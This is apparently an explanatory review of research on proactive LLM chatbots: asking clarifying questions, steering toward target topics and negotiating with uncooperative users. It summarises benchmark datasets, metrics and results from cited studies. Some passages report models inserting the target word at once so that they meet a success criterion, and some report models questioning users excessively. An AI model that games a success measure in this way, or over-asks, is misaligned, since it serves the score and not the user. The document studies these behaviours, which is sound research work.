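# Proactivity in LLM conversation systems: asking clarifying questions, steering toward goals and handling uncooperative users

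## What does it mean for a chatbot to be proactive?

A proactive conversation system takes the initiative to reach a goal, rather than only responding to what the user asked. Most conversation systems today are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, built on large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to hold a conversation. People usually use these chatbots reactively, which means the user types a request, the model answers it, and nothing more happens until the user types again. A proactive system might instead ask what the user means before it answers, or steer the conversation toward an outcome that its operator has set.

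The term "proactive" comes from research on organisational behaviour, the study of people at work. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei et al., 2023) adopts it and defines a proactive agent as one that creates or controls the conversation by taking the initiative and anticipating how its moves will affect itself or the user. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson et al., 2026) points out that organisational psychology has a stricter definition, in which the behaviour must be self-started and must aim to change a future situation. The paper also objects that designers now call simple reminders and recommendations proactive.

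A chatbot that speaks first is not necessarily proactive. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timer, which goes off without a prompt but at a moment the user set in advance, so the system decides nothing. Under its definition, an action is proactive only if the system adds something the instruction did not already imply, has a real alternative (including silence), and chooses based on what it believes about the user's aims and the likely consequences. The action must also serve the user or a task the user and system share, a condition that a bot built to haggle against its user may not meet.

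### Mixed initiative

Human conversation is usually "mixed-initiative", meaning either side may take the lead, and computer scientists have long wanted machines that could converse the same way. An early attempt was SCHOLAR, a tutoring program Carbonell developed in 1970. Learners both asked SCHOLAR questions and answered questions from it, according to *SPL* (2024), a paper on a modern tutoring system.

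Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, tried to measure who leads a conversation. They sorted 1,862 turns of human conversation into assertions, commands, questions and prompts such as "uh-huh". Under their rules, a person who asserts, commands or asks generally controls that stretch of talk, unlike one who only prompts the other to continue. The balance depended heavily on the situation. The expert controlled 60% of the turns when callers sought financial advice and 51% when they sought software support, but 91% when instructing an apprentice in assembling a water pump, because the apprentice had little to contribute beyond carrying out the steps.

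The speaker leading the conversation is not always the one leading the task. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* illustrates this with two agents planning a rail shipment. One proposes a route, and the other objects that an engine is already using that track. The second agent briefly takes the lead in the conversation by objecting, but the first still leads the task because the second hasn't proposed a new plan.

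Some office software in the 1990s took some initiative, unlike a search engine, which returns results only after someone submits a query. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) lists among the early attempts Clippit, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, and LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut is more instructive because its designer worked out when it should intervene. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how the program read each email the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment.

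The choice between acting and staying out of the way rests on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *B* be what the user gains if the program acts when help is wanted, compared with its doing nothing, and let *L* be what the user loses if it acts when help is not wanted. Acting is better on average when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which happens once *p* rises above

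*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If an unwanted intervention does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure. If it is too unsure to act but has enough reason to suspect that the user wants help, it should ask. Asking can also bother the user needlessly, and Horvitz tells designers to take that into account. More recently, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* that people may find a carelessly designed proactive system intrusive.

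### How chat models learn to respond

A chat model's habits come from several stages of training. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in text. In *instruction tuning*, developers then train it on requests paired with good responses until it reliably carries out requests. Next, they tune it on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions serve as the reward that the chat model is trained to maximise.

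In the basic form of both kinds of tuning, the user has already said what they want and the model learns to produce a good reply. *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic evaluation of chatbots' proactivity, started from the observation that developers had trained all these systems to follow instructions, so nobody could assume that they would take the initiative when a conversation called for it.

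### Three standard tests

That evaluation used three kinds of conversation, and much of the later research has kept to them.

**Clarification.** Many requests are underspecified, meaning that they leave out information a good answer needs or have several reasonable readings. A clarifying question is one the system asks to find out what the user means or needs before it answers or acts. Suppose a user writes, "Book me a table at Luigi's on Friday", in a town with two restaurants of that name. A reactive system replies, "Done! Table for two at Luigi's on Mill Street, 7 pm." A proactive one replies, "There's a Luigi's on Mill Street and another by the station. Which one, and for how many people?"

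Researchers usually split clarification into two tasks. The system must first recognise that a request needs clarifying, then ask a question that would resolve what is unclear. A system that asks "Could you tell me more?" has done only the first. Under-clarification means answering or acting on a guess when a question was needed. The opposite error is over-asking, as when a system questions every user about every booking.

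In **target-guided dialogue**, the system must lead the user to a target topic or outcome, and the user does not know what the target is. Say the target is a local jazz festival and the user remarks, "I spent the whole weekend repainting the kitchen." A reactive reply is "That sounds like hard work. What colour did you choose?" A proactive reply might be "A whole weekend! I hope you had some music on. What do you like to paint to?"

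The second reply is one step closer to jazz and still follows from what the user said. Both matter because the usual criteria are whether the conversation reaches the target and whether the transitions are smooth. Naming the festival right away would meet the first criterion but not the second. An early paper of this kind, *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals* (2019), had the system plan a path to the goal through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links people, films and other entities.

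In **non-collaborative dialogue**, the system and the user have conflicting goals. The standard case is haggling, and another is persuading people to give to charity. For example, a chatbot might be buying a used bicycle for someone who hopes to pay $140. The list price is $200, and the seller writes, "I could let it go for $190." A reactive system would reply, "$190 works for me, thank you!", while a proactive one would reply, "It'll need new tyres soon, so I was thinking of $150. Could you meet me there?"

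One measure of the buyer's success is the discount obtained divided by the discount the buyer was aiming for. Settling at $190 gives (200 − 190) / (200 − 140), or about 0.17, while settling at $170 gives 0.5. A polite, agreeable model can score poorly on this measure without making any mistake that an ordinary test of helpfulness would catch.

The field is broader than the three tests. The survey by Deng, Lei and colleagues also covers systems that volunteer useful information during a booking, draw out a shopper's preferences, or respond constructively when a user proposes something harmful.

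Researchers also disagree about whether asking a clarifying question is proactive. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's proactivity by how well it asks such questions, whereas *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) excludes clarification-seeking from its definition. Tang and colleagues count a question as proactive only if no fixed procedure required it and the answer can change what the system does next.

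### Two kinds of uncooperative user

The term "non-collaborative" also has two meanings, which can mislead anyone who compares results across papers. *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* (Li, Qian et al., 2019) uses it for settings such as negotiation and persuasion, in which the user and system do not share a goal. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song et al., 2025) uses it for customers who want what the system provides but are hard to serve. That paper studies tool agents, which are language models that complete tasks by calling software functions, such as a booking system, while talking to a user.

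Shim and colleagues describe four ways users can be difficult. Some users request a service that the software cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking function has no option for seats. Others start chatting about their travels and complain if the agent ignores it. Some lose their temper after a delay ("Stop wasting my time and just get it done!"). Others send fragments that are either very terse ("Book train, 2") or cut off mid-word ("I want to res").

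The system should behave quite differently in the two situations. A booking agent dealing with an impatient traveller succeeds if the traveller gets the right ticket, but a buying agent fails if it simply pays the $190 a seller is holding out for. A model could be very good with one kind of user and very bad with the other, so a result about "non-collaborative users" means little unless we know which kind the researchers meant.

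*Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies target-guided chat, in which the system steers the conversation toward a chosen topic. In one example, it steers from the Hong Kong actor Andy Lau to the film *Raging Fire*. The "non-cooperative" user changes the subject when they don't like the system's topics. This user doesn't oppose the target but has no stake in reaching it, so the system has to weigh a quick route to the target against topics the user would enjoy.

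### How researchers test a conversation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare models. Most benchmarks for language models are themselves reactive. Harfi and colleagues note that in widely used ones, from general-knowledge exams to programming tasks, the user asks, the model answers, and the score depends only on how well the answer meets the explicit request.

Testing a chatbot's initiative requires a user whose replies depend on what the system has just said. Human volunteers are slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use a *user simulator*, which in current work is a language model that plays the user. Shim and colleagues give theirs a goal (a train for two people, say), instructions on how to behave, and the conversation so far. The simulator and the agent take turns writing messages until the simulator ends the conversation. Because the simulator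 may forget to mention something the agent needs, they added a component that tracks which parts of the goal it has conveyed and makes sure it conveys the rest. Otherwise the agent could be marked as failing over a detail it never received. They then compare the final booking database with the correct one, and only an exact match counts as success.

Many proactive moves leave no such trace in a database. Researchers often score these with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's responses, usually against a written rubric. In one test conversation from Harfi and colleagues, the user asks what belongs in a design review package and mentions in passing that the project's coordinator is away for the week. The rubric, written before any model answers, specifies the unspoken need: somebody has to own the coordinator's unfinished work, and the schedule is at risk. Qwen3.5-397B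 pointed out the gap and its effect on the timetable, and passed. GPT-5.5 noted the coordination problem but mostly returned the checklist the user had asked for, and received partial credit. The judge must support each score with a reason and a verbatim quotation from the response so a person can check it.

One number, the *F1 score*, comes up again and again in research on clarification. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's clarifying questions that were needed, and recall is the share of the unclear requests on which it asked. F1 is their harmonic mean,

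F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Take 100 requests, 20 of them unclear, and a system that asks about ten, eight of which really were unclear. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.53. A system that asks every time has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. A system that never asks gets 0, although it made the right choice on 80 of the 100 requests. Simple accuracy would hide that failure, which is the main reason for using F1 here. The score has a bias of its own, however: it penalises a needless question exactly as much as a missed one, whatever the two errors cost the user.

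## What did the first systematic evaluation of chatbots find in 2023?

In December 2023, Deng and colleagues published an evaluation of two chatbots on clarification, target-guided dialogue and haggling. They tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI froze in March 2023 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the datasets and measures, which still have some of the same flaws.

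### Three ways to prompt the same model

Deng and colleagues did not retrain either model. They changed only the prompt. *Standard prompting* supplies the background and the conversation and tells the model to respond. The model then produces a reply with probability

*p*(*r* | *D*, *C*),

where *r* is the reply, *D* is the task background, *C* is the conversation so far and the bar means "given". The background depends on the test. It may be the document the user is asking about, the topic the system has to reach, or the description and target price of an item for sale.

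*Proactive prompting* adds a menu of moves. The model picks one and writes a reply to match:

*p*(*a*, *r* | *D*, *C*, *A*).

Here *A* is the set of available dialogue acts, which are labels for what an utterance does, and *a* is the act the model picks. In the clarification test, the model can either answer or ask a clarifying question. A seller has more acts to choose from, including accepting an offer and proposing a counter-price. In target-guided dialogue, the model picks the next topics instead of a dialogue act.

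*Proactive Chain-of-Thought*, or ProCoT, makes the model write out its reasoning, *t*, before it chooses:

*p*(*t*, *a*, *r* | *D*, *C*, *A*).

Because a language model writes its output in order, this is the same as

*p*(*t* | *D*, *C*, *A*) × *p*(*a* | *t*, *D*, *C*, *A*) × *p*(*r* | *a*, *t*, *D*, *C*, *A*).

ProCoT might help with the middle term, since the model writes out its analysis before choosing its move. One of the prompts includes a story in which a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the user asks what colour "it" was. Once the model has written that there are two books, a clarifying question follows more naturally than a colour.

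Deng and colleagues ran each prompt "zero-shot", with instructions alone, and "one-shot", with one worked example added. The standard instructions in the clarification test don't mention asking questions, so the zero-shot result shows what the chatbots did by default. The results for proactive prompting and ProCoT show what they could do when told that asking was an option.

### Clarification: asking helped by instruction

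The clarification test used two datasets. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built one of them, *Abg-CoQA*, from existing conversations about short passages, such as children's stories and news articles. They kept only the last one or two exchanges before each question, so some questions lost the context that had made them clear. Crowdworkers marked 994 of the 8,615 questions as ambiguous and wrote a clarifying question for each.

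People often disagree about which questions are ambiguous. When two workers labelled the same 68 questions, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the judgements counted as a model's mistakes on this dataset will therefore be ones that another person would accept.

Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *PACIFIC*, built the second dataset from questions about company financial reports. Annotators removed one detail from questions that named several. For instance, they cut "lease and loan receivables" from a question about the average recorded investment in those receivables, and the correct response became "What kind of recorded investment are you asking about?"

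Human judges then decided whether each question the chatbots produced would help to resolve the ambiguity. These are the helpfulness scores, out of 100, with one worked example in the prompt:

| Dataset | Model | Standard | Proactive | ProCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | ChatGPT | 0.0 | 23.5 | 45.9 |
| Abg-CoQA | Vicuna-13B | 0.0 | 4.5 | 22.7 |
| PACIFIC | ChatGPT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 35.8 |
| PACIFIC | Vicuna-13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 |

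Neither model asked a clarifying question under standard prompting, even though the reply in the worked example for the story about the two books was a clarifying question.

A passage about Santa Claus shows how the prompts changed ChatGPT's behaviour. Santa gives his reindeer candy to keep up their energy, and a good meal so that he needn't share the cookies children leave him. The user asks why "he" makes sure they are well fed. With standard prompting, ChatGPT guessed, answering that the reindeer need energy for the journey. With proactive prompting, it asked who "he" was, although this was already clear. With ProCoT, it listed several reasons from the story, called the question ambiguous and asked which reason the user meant. The human annotator's question was more specific, offering a choice between the candy and the meal.

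For comparison, the best fine-tuned systems, smaller models trained on each dataset, scored 56.0 on Abg-CoQA and 80.1 on PACIFIC. The 56.0 comes from Guo and colleagues, who checked 50 questions by hand. With so few questions, sampling error alone is about 14 points either way, and different people judged ChatGPT's questions, so it is hard to be confident that ChatGPT's 45.9 was worse. The gap on PACIFIC is much larger.

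#### Did the models know when to ask?

Deng and colleagues used F1 to score how well the models identified requests that needed a clarifying question. On Abg-CoQA, ChatGPT with one-shot ProCoT scored 27.9, compared with 23.6 for the best fine-tuned system. They concluded that ProCoT had largely overcome the models' failure to ask, at least outside specialised domains.

Those F1 scores look less impressive beside a system that asks every single time. If *n* of *N* requests are ambiguous, such a system has a recall of 1 and a precision of *n*/*N*, which gives

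F1 = 2*n* / (*n* + *N*).

The Abg-CoQA test set has 123 ambiguous and 932 unambiguous questions, according to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a later paper that uses the same data. A system that always asked for clarification would therefore get an F1 score of 20.9. The fine-tuned system scored less than three points above that, and ChatGPT scored seven points above it.

On PACIFIC, the comparison is worse for ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues used the validation set, where 320 of 1,982 turns call for a question, so a system that always asked would score 27.8. ChatGPT with ProCoT scored about the same, 28.0 zero-shot and 27.7 one-shot, while the fine-tuned system scored 86.9.

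The scores are poor evidence that ChatGPT could tell an unclear financial question from a clear one. They also don't show that it asked every time, since many combinations of precision and recall produce the same F1, and the results table gives neither. There is better evidence that ProCoT made ChatGPT's questions more useful when a question was needed.

#### Why the finance questions were harder

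Deng and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's failed clarifications from each dataset by type of error, all from one-shot ProCoT. ChatGPT asked about the wrong aspect of the request in 30% of the failures on PACIFIC, the finance dataset, and 21% on Abg-CoQA. Its questions were too vague to be useful in 23% on PACIFIC and 16% on Abg-CoQA, and asked for something the user had already made clear in 5% and 15%. The researchers took the higher rates of wrong and vague questions on PACIFIC as a sign that ChatGPT lacked knowledge of finance.

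ChatGPT's most common failure was not producing a clarifying question in the required form, and sometimes it produced none at all. These cases made up 42% of its failures on PACIFIC and 48% on Abg-CoQA. When asked for a company's average operating income without specifying a time period, it replied that the document did not contain the information.

Some of the "wrong aspect" failures are also debatable. In one example, a user asked about the increase or decrease in "the cost". The reference question was which period the user meant, but ChatGPT asked which cost. A person who didn't know which detail the annotators had deleted might well have asked the same thing.

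The fine-tuned system had an advantage here that has little to do with finance. PACIFIC's annotators removed exactly one detail at a time, and their clarifying questions mostly follow a few patterns, such as "Which period are you asking about?" A model trained on nearly 1,900 such turns can learn both the wording and which details are usually missing. In the original PACIFIC experiments, a fine-tuned model reproduced the reference question word for word in 77% of validation cases. ChatGPT was given at most one example, so it had little information about what the annotators wanted.

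### Target-guided dialogue: success by blurting it out

The chatbots were far better at reaching a target topic. The first of two datasets, *OTTers* (Sevegnani, Howcroft and colleagues, 2021), tests a single step. Crowdworkers received two sentences on different topics and wrote a line leading from one to the other as smoothly as possible. For example, one person mentioned gardening to get from spending time outside to enjoying flowers.

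Deng and colleagues measured how often a model's predicted topics matched the keywords in the human-written links. On the strictest version of this measure, ChatGPT scored 13.4 with zero-shot standard prompting, compared with 7.8 for the best fine-tuned system. One-shot ProCoT, which adds a reasoning step, raised ChatGPT's score to 17.7. Proactive prompting, which gives the model a list of possible moves without the reasoning step, lowered it to 7.5 zero-shot and 8.6 one-shot.

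A reply can include the target keywords and still change the subject unnaturally. In one case, the user said they loved dogs, and the target words were "piano" and "listen". A human linked the topics by saying that their own dogs fall asleep to music. ChatGPT, under standard prompting, called dogs amazing companions, then asked whether the user had tried listening to music while playing the piano.

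The second dataset, TGConv, tests whole conversations. *TopKG* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) selected small-talk dialogues in which a chain of related words runs from the opening to a final word, such as outside, garden, flower, colour, art. The final word is the target, which is "easy" if it is common in the dataset and "hard" if it is rare. The system converses with a simulated user and succeeds if the target word appears within eight turns.

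With zero-shot standard prompting, ChatGPT reached 97.5% of easy targets and 96.3% of hard ones, in an average of about 2.3 turns. The best fine-tuned system managed 66.3% and 30.1%. Three human annotators then rated 100 simulated dialogues per method from 0 to 2. These are their average ratings for easy targets, with one worked example for the chatbots:

| System | Coherence of the whole dialogue | Efficiency in reaching the target |
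|---|---|---|
| TopKG (fine-tuned) | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| ChatGPT, standard | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| ChatGPT, ProCoT | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Vicuna-13B, standard | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Vicuna-13B, ProCoT | 1.57 | 1.70 |

ChatGPT was the most efficient and the least coherent. These results go together because the test counts a conversation as a success once the target word appears, even if the user takes no interest in it. ChatGPT was very good at working words into fluent sentences, so it could succeed in its first reply and gained nothing by waiting for an opening. It had also received the target in its prompt, and a model trained to follow instructions may well mention a target at once.

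In one of the hard cases, the target is "Gaullist", and the user opens by saying that they don't enjoy wine but do enjoy psychology journals. The test counts both ChatGPT and Vicuna with ProCoT as successful here. ChatGPT immediately asked whether the user had read any Gaullist political philosophy. Vicuna took four turns and reached the target by claiming to have been reading "gaullist psychology journals".

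Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2, a much weaker language model from 2019, also tended to go straight to a sentence containing the target, and human raters disliked the results. But GPT-2 reached only 22.3% of easy targets, and ChatGPT improved mostly at forcing the target word into the conversation.

ProCoT made ChatGPT's dialogues more coherent with almost no loss of efficiency, but human raters still found them less coherent than those of the fine-tuned TopKG. The automatic coherence measure, which compares the meaning of each reply with that of the previous utterance, scored ChatGPT's standard dialogues above TopKG's (0.42 to 0.31), the reverse of the human ranking. A reply can share many words with the last message and still change the subject abruptly.

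### Non-collaborative dialogue: the seller who gives in

For the third test, Deng and colleagues used CraigslistBargain, a set of 6,682 negotiations between people. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to play buyer and seller, using real advertisements from the classified site Craigslist. Both could see the list price, but only the buyer saw a suggested target of 50%, 70% or 90% of the list price. In one dialogue, the buyer of a ten-year-old television listed at $275 offers $150, the seller counters with $245, and they settle on $225 with free delivery.

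The chatbots played the seller. They did not negotiate a whole sale, though. They read a human negotiation up to a certain point and wrote the seller's next line, and annotators read off the price the seller was now asking. The *sale-to-list ratio* expresses that price as a position between the buyer's target and the list price:

ratio = (seller's current price − buyer's target) / (list price − buyer's target).

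A seller who sells at the full list price scores 1, and one who sells at the buyer's target price scores 0. This reverses the buyer's score from the earlier bicycle example, and the two scores add up to 1 at any given price.

Take an item listed at $100 whose buyer hopes to pay $60. There is $40 to argue over, so a ratio of 0.48 means a price of $60 + 0.48 × $40 = $79.20. The average ratios for ChatGPT, with one worked example, translate as follows:

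| Prompt | Sale-to-list ratio | Price in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 0.43 | $77.20 |
| Standard | 0.48 | $79.20 |
| ProCoT | 0.54 | $81.60 |
| ChatGPT given the human seller's strategy | 0.64 | $85.60 |

In the last condition, the prompt told ChatGPT which dialogue acts and negotiation strategies the human seller had used at that point, and ChatGPT only had to put them into words. It asked for more money, and annotators found it more persuasive. This is the study's best evidence for its main conclusion about bargaining, that ChatGPT could write a good negotiator's messages but was bad at choosing the strategy.

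ChatGPT's choices seldom matched the human seller's. With one-shot ProCoT, it reached an F1 of 16.3 on predicting dialogue acts, about half the best fine-tuned system's 33.4. On predicting the broader negotiation strategies, its AUC was between 50 and 56, where random guessing would score 50.

To see what ChatGPT was doing instead, Deng and colleagues trained a classifier to label its standard replies and compared the labels with the human seller's acts. The two mistakes that stood out were that ChatGPT often named a price when the human seller was still exchanging greetings and waiting for the buyer to start, and that it often accepted the buyer's offer when the human seller made a counter-offer.

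The second mistake is costly. Suppose the buyer in the example above offers $70. A seller who accepts ends with a ratio of 0.25. A seller who counters with $85 is at about 0.63 and can still lower the price. Human sellers don't always make the best move, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error, but accepting early gives up any chance of a better price.

With proactive prompting and ProCoT, ChatGPT mostly made counter-offers instead of accepting offers, though the counter-offers were not always good. In one negotiation over a $50 computer table and chair, the human seller had already come down to $40 and the buyer had offered $32. With standard or proactive prompting, ChatGPT asked for $45, more than the seller's last offer. With ProCoT it asked for $38, while the human seller's actual reply was $35.

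ChatGPT's tone was accommodating too. It relied on hedging, politeness and thanks, whereas human sellers more often expressed positive or negative feelings about the offer. ProCoT made ChatGPT somewhat more assertive, but when annotators chose which reply they would rather use as the seller, they only slightly favored ProCoT over standard prompting. They preferred ProCoT in 24% of cases and standard prompting in 20%, and the rest were ties.

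#### What happened in live negotiations

Having a chatbot write one line in somebody else's negotiation cannot show where its own choices would lead. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this criticism themselves in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, and reran the three prompts in complete simulated negotiations. A June 2023 version of ChatGPT played both sides in 188 cases, with a limit of eight turns. The system being tested was now the buyer, so they reversed the ratio to make higher scores better for the buyer. They counted a failed negotiation as 0.

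| Prompt | Deals reached | Average ratio, failures as 0 | Average ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3% | 0.159 | 0.41 |
| Proactive | 56.4% | 0.249 | 0.44 |
| ProCoT | 53.2% | 0.249 | 0.47 |

The last column is the average ratio divided by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. It shows that most of the apparent gain from proactive prompting and ProCoT came from closing more sales, and much less from better prices. Proactive prompting, which had made ChatGPT a softer seller in the earlier test, did as well as ProCoT overall.

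The tendency to compromise also appeared when a small trained model chose the negotiation moves. Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2 got better prices than ChatGPT but reached fewer deals, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was the most willing to compromise.

### How far the results reach

The evaluation covered only two models, so it offers limited support for claims about chatbots in general. Deng and colleagues wanted to include GPT-4 and larger open models but cited the expense; their ChatGPT runs cost about $120 in all. They also warned that other prompts might give different results. On Vicuna, they tried three different worked examples and three human-written versions of the ProCoT reasoning. The scores changed, especially with the choice of example, but the overall pattern held. The main evaluation used the best-performing version of the reasoning for each dataset, which biases the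 comparison somewhat in ProCoT's favour.

Several of the automatic scores measure word overlap with a single human reply, so a good reply that uses other words can score poorly. On Abg-CoQA, switching ChatGPT from one-shot proactive prompting to ProCoT raised the helpfulness of its questions from 23.5 to 45.9. But its score on BLEU-1, which counts individual words shared with the reference, fell from 23.4 to 18.4.

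Only the TGConv test continued the conversation after the chatbot's reply, and it used a simulated user. Nobody answered the clarifying questions in the first test, so the study could not measure whether asking them improved the final answer.

Reasoning before acting also does not always help. *ProAgentBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict when a computer user would want assistance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large model, from 69.5% to 71.3%, but cut the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B from 51.7% to 41.0%. The small model predicted a need for help much less often, so its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.17.

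Later researchers have revisited all three findings. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models to ask clarifying questions, using PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, and *ProactiveEval* (2025) examines guidance in newer chatbots. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) still uses CraigslistBargain for bargaining and scores a failed negotiation as 0, so a system that walks away from a terrible price scores no higher than one that accepts it.

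## Do today's models ask when a request is unclear?

Today's models usually don't ask when a request is unclear, unless they are set up with asking as an explicit option. Chatbots answering ordinary questions without special instructions almost never ask for clarification. Agents with a tool for contacting the user can ask far more often, but in one set of tests from 2026, they asked in anywhere from 0% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of work.

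Deciding to ask instead of guessing is a separate skill from noticing that a request is unclear and from asking a useful question. With the two restaurants called Luigi's, a model could fail to realise there were two, realise it but book one anyway, or ask only what time the user wants to eat.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used the same questions to measure whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They drew 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

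Ten models answered every question, and a judge model checked each response for a clarifying question. In a separate run, the researchers asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of them, working without any retrieved text:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
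|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, close to the zero that Deng and colleagues found in 2023 with standard prompts. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of these questions ambiguous but asked about almost none of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

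The evidence that models recognize ambiguous questions is weaker than the evidence that they fail to ask about them. GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. If we average each model's accuracy on clear questions and on ambiguous ones, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, while random guessing would score 50%. The prompt may partly explain these low scores, because it defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different time periods or contexts, which is true of many questions that people find perfectly clear. Overall, the models were poor at noticing ambiguity and much worse at deciding to ask about it.

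Even when models correctly called a question ambiguous, they didn't always identify the same ambiguity as people did. Models were more likely than people to say that two things shared a name, and less likely to say that the question's scope was unclear, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?"

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but didn't make any of them ask for clarification more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. The models seem to treat a question as settled when one passage contains a good answer, even if another passage would have supported a different one.

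All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) includes some results for newer ones. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out from 24 pieces that look alike. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the person's instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%, with GPT-5.5 somewhere between them. Many of the instructions were clear enough, so the ideal rate is well below 100%. But the models seldom asked even though they had some sense that an instruction was vague. When the researchers had them assign a probability to each piece, they spread the probability more widely across the pieces as the instructions became vaguer.

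The models also failed to notice some unclear requests. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' probabilities. People couldn't make up for this. In a study with 210 participants, those who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices.

Newer models may ask fewer needless questions. *ABISS* (2026) tests models that turn plain-language questions into database queries. On questions that were already answerable, Qwen3.8-Flash asked for clarification 2% of the time, while the much older Qwen2.5-7B asked 42% of the time. When models didn't ask about an ambiguous question, they tended to choose the same default reading, and they asked less often when that default was strong.

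### Unclear requests over several turns

One clarifying question may not be enough, because the user's answer can be vague too. An earlier benchmark, CLAMBER (2024), tested whether models could detect ambiguity and write a clarifying question, but it stopped after a single turn. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six simulated users, for 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. One user answers precisely, one refuses to clarify, and the other four give answers that are, respectively, vague, off-topic, self-contradictory and factually wrong.

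At each turn the model must either ask or answer. Asking is right at the start. After a precise reply or a refusal the model should answer, and after the other four kinds of reply it should generally ask again. These are the shares of correct decisions for half of the models:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 64.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
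| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 56.9% | 55.9% |
| o3 | 71.8% | 46.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4% | 50.6% | 20.9% |

Luo and colleagues report that models consistently tend to answer too early, and increasingly so as the conversation goes on. The drop at turn 2 is partly due to the study's design, because only that turn includes the precise and refusing users. A model that always asked would do badly there and well again at turn 3, which is the pattern Gemini and Claude show. It is fairer to compare turn 1 with turn 3, where asking is nearly always right. All ten models did worse at turn 3, and Qwen2.5-7B did far worse.

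The bias isn't consistent across models, though. Gemini and Claude erred by asking too often. Gemini chose correctly for only 14.5% of the users who refused to clarify, and kept questioning the rest. Claude kept questioning such users about two thirds of the time, and asked again almost as often when the user had already given a precise answer. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the paper's tables are hard to reconcile. For example, Llama-3.1-8B averages 71.2% across the six users but never exceeds 53.4% on any turn.

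A judge model also scored the questions from 0 to 5, and its scores correlated moderately with people's scores (0.66). The models wrote better questions when a concrete detail was missing than when the user's underlying goal or preference was unclear.

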